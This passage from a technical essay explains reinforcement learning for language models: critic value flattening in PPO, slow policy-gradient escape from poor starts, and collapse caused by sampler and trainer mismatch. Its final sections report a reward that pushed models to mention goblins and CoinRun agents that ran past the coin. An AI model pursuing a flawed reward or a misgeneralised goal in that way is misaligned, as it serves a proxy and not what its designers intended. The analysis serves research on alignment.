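Squaring this and averaging over the tokens gives a cross term, 2·(v̄ − R) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero, so the loss is

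(1/T) · Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term measures how well the average prediction fits the outcome, and the second penalizes any variation in the predictions within the response. For example, predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 in a successful response give a loss of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, while a constant prediction of 0.6 gives 0.16.

It would be wrong to conclude that the squared loss favours flat predictions in general. Consider all the responses that pass through some state, and let p be the share that succeed. The average loss in that state is

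(v − p)² + p·(1 − p)

which is lowest at v = p, the true value. For instance, let every response start with a 50% chance of success and then move, with equal probability, to a state where the chance is 90% or one where it is 10%. Predicting the true values costs 0.04 in variation but lowers the first term from 0.25 to 0.13, so the total is 0.17 instead of 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the penalty therefore can't flatten the predictions. The cause must be finite data and the way updates to one state affect others.

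Data are scarce because a long unfinished response typically occurs only once in training, with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The critic can lower its loss on such data by predicting that outcome at every token.

Correcting the critic's prediction in one state also changes its predictions in neighbouring states, because neighbouring states differ by one token and have nearly the same hidden representation. Suppose the critic's output is w·h, where h is a vector of length 1 that represents the state, and the vectors for two neighbouring states have a dot product of 0.99. Correcting one prediction then moves the other by 99% as much. If both predictions are too low by the same amount, each moves by 1.99 times its own correction. If one is too low and the other equally too high, the corrections nearly cancel, and each moves by only 0.01 times its own correction. The critic therefore learns the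 average of the two values about 200 times faster than the difference between them. For distant states with a dot product of 0.5, the ratio is only 3, so the critic learns slow trends across a response much more easily than sharp changes. Li and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-4B-Base, the critic's gradients were very similar at nearby tokens and became less similar with distance.

### Training the critic on fewer states

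Li and colleagues therefore applied the critic's loss at only three points in each response, after 30%, 60% and 90% of its length. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens had a fourth point at 95%. The critic still produced a value for every token, and the rest of PPO stayed the same.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the new critic's squared error on value changes within a response was 36%, 11% and 21% lower at the three points. The new critic was trained on these points, so the results may make it look more accurate than it is. Each critic also had to predict the values of its own policy, and one policy's values may be easier to predict than another's.

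The smaller model's policy improved more. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, while Qwen3-8B-Base's average rose from 48.5% to 50.5%.

Further tests with the smaller model show that using fewer points isn't enough. Three points at random positions scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, while points at 20%, 50% and 80% scored 44.7%. Three to eight spaced points worked about equally well, but most of the benefit disappeared at 16. Leaving out the extra point in long responses lowered the score by 1.5 points and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1% to 18%.

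The variance penalty still applies in full to the selected points, so a weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation. Random positions failed, which suggests that spacing and coverage of the end matter more. But these tests measured the policy's performance rather than the critic's accuracy, so they don't prove that less flattening caused the improvement.

### A critic accurate enough to replace the reward

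Other evidence from 2026 is much more favorable to critics. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic for Qwen3-4B-Base over 800 PPO steps with about 560,000 automatically checked solutions. They then froze it and used its score at the end of each response as the only reward for further training. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO with checked answers. Both started from 40.0%, so neither gained much, and the comparison could easily have missed a small difference between the rewards.

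The stronger evidence is how well the critic separated correct responses from incorrect ones. The study measures this by the AUC, the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On finished responses from the trained policy, the AUC was 0.96. It was already 0.958 after 256 tokens, but largely because the critic's scores reflected the difficulty of the problem. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUC was near chance after 256 tokens, 0.60 after 1,024, and 0.84 after 4,096.

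The scores were also not true probabilities. Across nine versions of the critic, the best cut-off between correct and incorrect responses ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower. When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. They had to correct for length and turn the score into a yes-or-no reward to keep training stable.

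Most of the conflict arises because the papers test different tasks. *Unlocking the Critic* tests whether a critic can tell good responses from bad ones, mostly near the end. *VinePPO* and the study of value flattening test whether it can tell good steps from bad ones within a response. A critic can do the first task well and the second badly. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, the ordinary critic became better at separating correct from incorrect responses during training, while its predictions varied less within each response.

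The amount of training may also matter. As the critic in *Unlocking the Critic* trained, its explained variance rose to about 0.55 and it became better at ranking attempts at the same problem. But the *VinePPO* critics had higher explained variance, though on different problems and models, and the one tested could hardly rank individual steps.

It would help settle the question to test the frozen critic the way Kazemnejad and colleagues tested theirs. At several points in a response, they compared five alternative next steps, using 256 continuations from each. If the frozen critic chose the best step no more often than chance except near the end of a response, the studies would agree. If it also chose well early on, longer training would be the likelier explanation for the different results, and flattening would be a fault of undertrained critics rather than of the method.

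## Why the trained policy may not be the intended one

A policy can go wrong for reasons other than an inaccurate critic. Training may stop short of the best policy for the reward, the reward may not measure what the designers want, or the policy may behave well in training but do something else on new inputs. Better optimisation helps only with the first problem, and it can make the behaviour worse if the reward is wrong.

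### The closest value function can give the worse policy

Some methods learn a value function and then take whichever action leads to the highest estimated value. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) gives a two-state example in which this fails even though the value function is the most accurate one available.

The reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. From either state, action a leads to state 2 with probability ⅔ and to state 1 with probability ⅓, and action b does the reverse. The best policy always takes a. With γ = 0.6, its true values are 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2.

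The estimates share a single weight w, with V(1) = 2w and V(2) = w. The best policy spends a third of its time in state 1, so the mean squared error of the estimates is

⅓·(2w − 1)² + ⅔·(w − 2)²

The mean squared error is lowest at w = 1, where the estimates are 2 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. These estimates rank the states in the wrong order, so an agent that relies on them takes b, and its average reward falls from ⅔ to ⅓ per step. Any negative weight would rank the states correctly. At w = −1, for example, the estimates are −2 and −1, so the agent takes a, even though the mean squared error is 9 instead of 1.

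Here, the data come from the best policy, the targets are whole returns without bootstrapping, and the weight converges to the setting with the lowest error. Baxter and Bartlett show that this weight still has the wrong sign for every discount factor, so the loss is not lowest at the intended setting. They chose the features to produce this result, and a second weight would remove the problem. But a network that can't fit every value exactly must leave some error somewhere, and the squared error doesn't depend on whether that error changes the ranking of the actions.

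### Plateaus and early commitment

Baxter and Bartlett instead adjust the policy's own weights in the direction that raises the reward. Methods that do this, such as PPO, are called policy-gradient methods.

In the simplest case, the policy is a table with a score for each action in each state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the slope of the expected return with respect to one score:

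d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in that state, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage. If the policy rarely takes an action, the slope for that action is small, however good the action is.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better action. The expected reward is then p, and its slope is p·(1 − p) for the better action's score and −p·(1 − p) for the other. With exact gradients and η = 0.1, the better action takes this long to reach a probability of 50%:

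| Starting probability of the better action | Slope at the start | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 67 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 5,100 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 50,000 |

In supervised learning with the cross-entropy loss, the slope for the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label, so the slope is largest when the network is most wrong. But the slope of the expected reward is tiny when the policy is almost entirely wrong as well as when it is almost entirely right. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't show that training has finished.

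With three actions, a mediocre action can delay a policy from learning the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two initial policies that both give 94% of the probability to the same suboptimal action. When the best action had 5% and the remaining one 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, training took more than 7,000 steps to move away from a suboptimal action, even with exact gradients.

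For example, suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.055, so the slope is 0.01 · 0.945 ≈ 0.009 for the best action and 0.05 · 0.845 ≈ 0.042 for the second-best. The second-best action's score therefore grows more than four times as fast. Once that action dominates, the best one has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a small probability, so it catches up very slowly.

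The delay can be much longer when a task involves several decisions in a row. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes a tree of 85 states with four actions in each, where the policy initially chose the best action with probability 7% and each of the others with probability 31%. The policy soon came within about 0.1 of the best possible value and stayed there for about 7 million steps, because it almost never took the best action in the first state.

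Real agents must also estimate the gradient from the actions they happen to take. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Suppose two actions earn 1 and 0.8, both start at 50%, and η = 1. If the agent takes the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 69%. The agent has a 23% chance of taking the worse action the first four times, which lowers the better action's probability to 13%. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 from the rewards would prevent this, because the worse action would then become less likely each time the agent took it. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) lists such noisy updates among the reasons policies come to put most of their probability on suboptimal actions.

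In theory, these policies recover if they use exact gradients and a table of scores. The shortfall eventually shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. For one state with K actions that all start equally likely, it is at most 5K²/t, so with ten actions it is at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps. But a policy that has already learned something doesn't start with equal probabilities, and escape from a bad start can be exponentially slow, as Mei and Osband (2026) note in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Their method gives more weight to actions that are both good and unlikely, and they prove that in a limiting case it removes the trap near suboptimal actions. The proofs cover tables, but the method also recovered faster from bad starts in a test with a small image-recognition network.

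Guarantees for policies with shared weights are weaker. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2021) notes that until 2019 researchers knew only that policy-gradient methods reach a local optimum. The paper's own bound compares the final policy with the best policy in its class, and it depends on how accurate the gradient is.

### Noisy gradients and a misleading objective

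Ilyas and colleagues measured the accuracy of gradient estimates in PPO and in TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a related method that limits how far the action probabilities can move at each update. Both methods usually estimate the gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. For a simulated humanoid robot, they computed a reference gradient from ten million steps and measured the cosine similarity between it and ordinary estimates. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

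The ordinary gradient estimates matched the reference poorly, and sometimes the similarity was zero or negative. Similarity fell as training went on and was lower for harder tasks. If noise reduced an estimate's similarity to 0.1, the noise would be about ten times as long as the true gradient, and reaching 0.7 would take about a hundred times as many independent samples. Steps from the same episode aren't independent, and episodes get longer as a walking robot learns not to fall. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, an update relies on about two episodes.

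The agents still improved, so a poor gradient doesn't make learning impossible. But these methods don't follow the gradient of the true reward directly. They maximise a surrogate objective, in its basic form the average of

(new probability of the action / old probability) · advantage

over actions that the old policy took. PPO also stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a range, here 0.8 to 1.2. The surrogate is a good guide only near the old policy, because a changed policy visits different states.

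Ilyas and colleagues estimated the true reward from a million steps at each of many points around the current weights. Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward rose in roughly the same directions. Later, weight changes that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more samples per update, the two agreed much better for TRPO, so noise explains much of the mismatch there. PPO's updates still led to lower true reward, so more data alone would not have fixed the problem. These 2018 experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so they don't show how often this happens in larger networks.

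PPO can also fail abruptly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, briefly raised the learning rate while training a simulated running robot. PPO collapsed and didn't recover, while SAC and a similar method, TD3, stayed stable, probably because they keep training on stored experience, whereas PPO has to learn from the new experience its damaged policy collects.

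### Collapse in language models

Reinforcement learning of language models can also collapse, and recent work has focused on two causes. One is that the policy stops exploring. Training makes successful responses more likely, so the policy samples fewer alternatives and has less and less to learn from. This shows up as a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for a split of 99% to 1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

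According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the fall in entropy comes mainly from tokens with positive advantages, and adjusting their weight in the loss can limit it. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), raising the coefficient of an added entropy reward from 0.001 to 0.005 prevented the collapse more effectively and improved test scores. But entropy is a poor proxy for performance, since its correlation with benchmark scores varied greatly between tasks in *Revisiting Entropy*.

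The other cause is that one program, built for speed, samples the responses while another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round and add numbers in different orders. In the BF16 format, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds to 256 each time, while adding the two ones first gives 258. The programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the gap is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference can send a token through a different part of the network.

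*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether this gap alone can make training collapse. The researchers built a sampler whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program and compared it with a standard one. They used REINFORCE to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights to do mathematics. With the standard sampler, the reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching sampler, it rose to 0.534. Since nothing else differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

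GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. Like PPO, it needs the old probability of each token. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the training reward stayed around 0.93 when these probabilities exactly matched the ones the sampler used to choose the tokens. When the training program recalculated them instead, they differed from the sampler's probabilities, which biased the updates, and the reward eventually collapsed to almost zero.

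Using the sampler's recorded probabilities avoided the total collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. According to the researchers, this happened because the gradient improves the policy the training program computes, but the sampler runs a slightly different one. In a short test, 17.3% of the tokens became more likely despite a negative advantage or less likely despite a positive one, compared with none when the sampler and training program matched exactly.

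Training can collapse even when the sampler and the training program assign nearly the same probabilities to tokens on average. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces many collapses to a few tokens, or even one, to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the training program gave one as low as 0.01. In the same response, the two probabilities usually differed by about 0.001.

The standard correction weights each token's gradient by the training program's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. If these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.01, the weight is 40, and one token can dominate the update. Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weighting can make the bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times as large as it is with no correction. They therefore cap large weights, most strictly for tokens to which the training program gives a high probability. The exact sampler's developers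 came close to its results by capping weights and also discarding responses with a large total mismatch, though this discarding can waste useful data.

More precise arithmetic reduces the gap itself. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), sampling in FP32 stabilised training in BF16 but was nearly three times slower. Using FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, in both programs worked best, with no loss of speed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training rather than being constant background noise, and proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems, so it is less clear how well the remedies work elsewhere.

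### A reward that favoured goblins

Even perfect optimisation won't produce the intended policy if the reward favours something else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless but unusually clear case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

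OpenAI trained its models with a reward for the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose, and the reward unintentionally favored mentions of creatures. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problems.

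The two-action calculation shows that even a slight preference in the reward can decide which answer the policy learns. If two otherwise equal answers receive rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, the slope is a hundredth of what it was with rewards of 1 and 0. Training then takes about a hundred times as long, but with exact gradients the policy still ends up choosing the second answer almost every time.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI attributes this to transfer within the model and to later training on text that earlier models had written, which contained many of the same words. The company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too. OpenAI's own account doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the model-written text.

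### The agent that ran past the coin

A policy can also fail when the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which ends the episode. The researchers used PPO to train agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

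When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the CoinRun agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. Unlike the models in the goblin case, which did well on a faulty reward, the CoinRun agents did badly on a correct one.

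In every training level, running to the coin and running to the right end required the same actions and earned the same 10 points, so no amount of further training on those levels could have favoured the coin. The outcome depended on which behaviour the network learned more easily. Unlike the BERT runs, which split between two strategies, the agents behaved the same way across several seeds, so training more of them and picking the best would not have helped.

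The critic had also learned the wrong thing. It gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The policy had instead learned to move right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Seeking the coin earned only slightly more reward, because an agent that ignores the coin often hits it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that this happens 55.5% of the time. Such an agent would therefore miss the coin in less than half of the levels where it is placed at random. With 2% of levels randomized, this lowers its average reward by at most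 0.09 points per level. Both goals earn the same reward in all the other levels, so this small difference is enough to favour seeking the coin.

The replication also shows that a raw success rate can be misleading. Its standard agent, trained with the coin always on the right, got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. That is less than four percentage points above the rate for an agent that ignores the coin, and better survival skills could explain the difference. The agent still ran past coins that weren't in its way.

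An agent can learn to collect a coin without training on every coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. The results were less encouraging in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese in larger and larger areas around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

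Also, varying the position helps only if position is the misleading clue. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape. Following either one had earned the same reward in training, and the agent could have learned which one the designers meant only from a level that separated the two.
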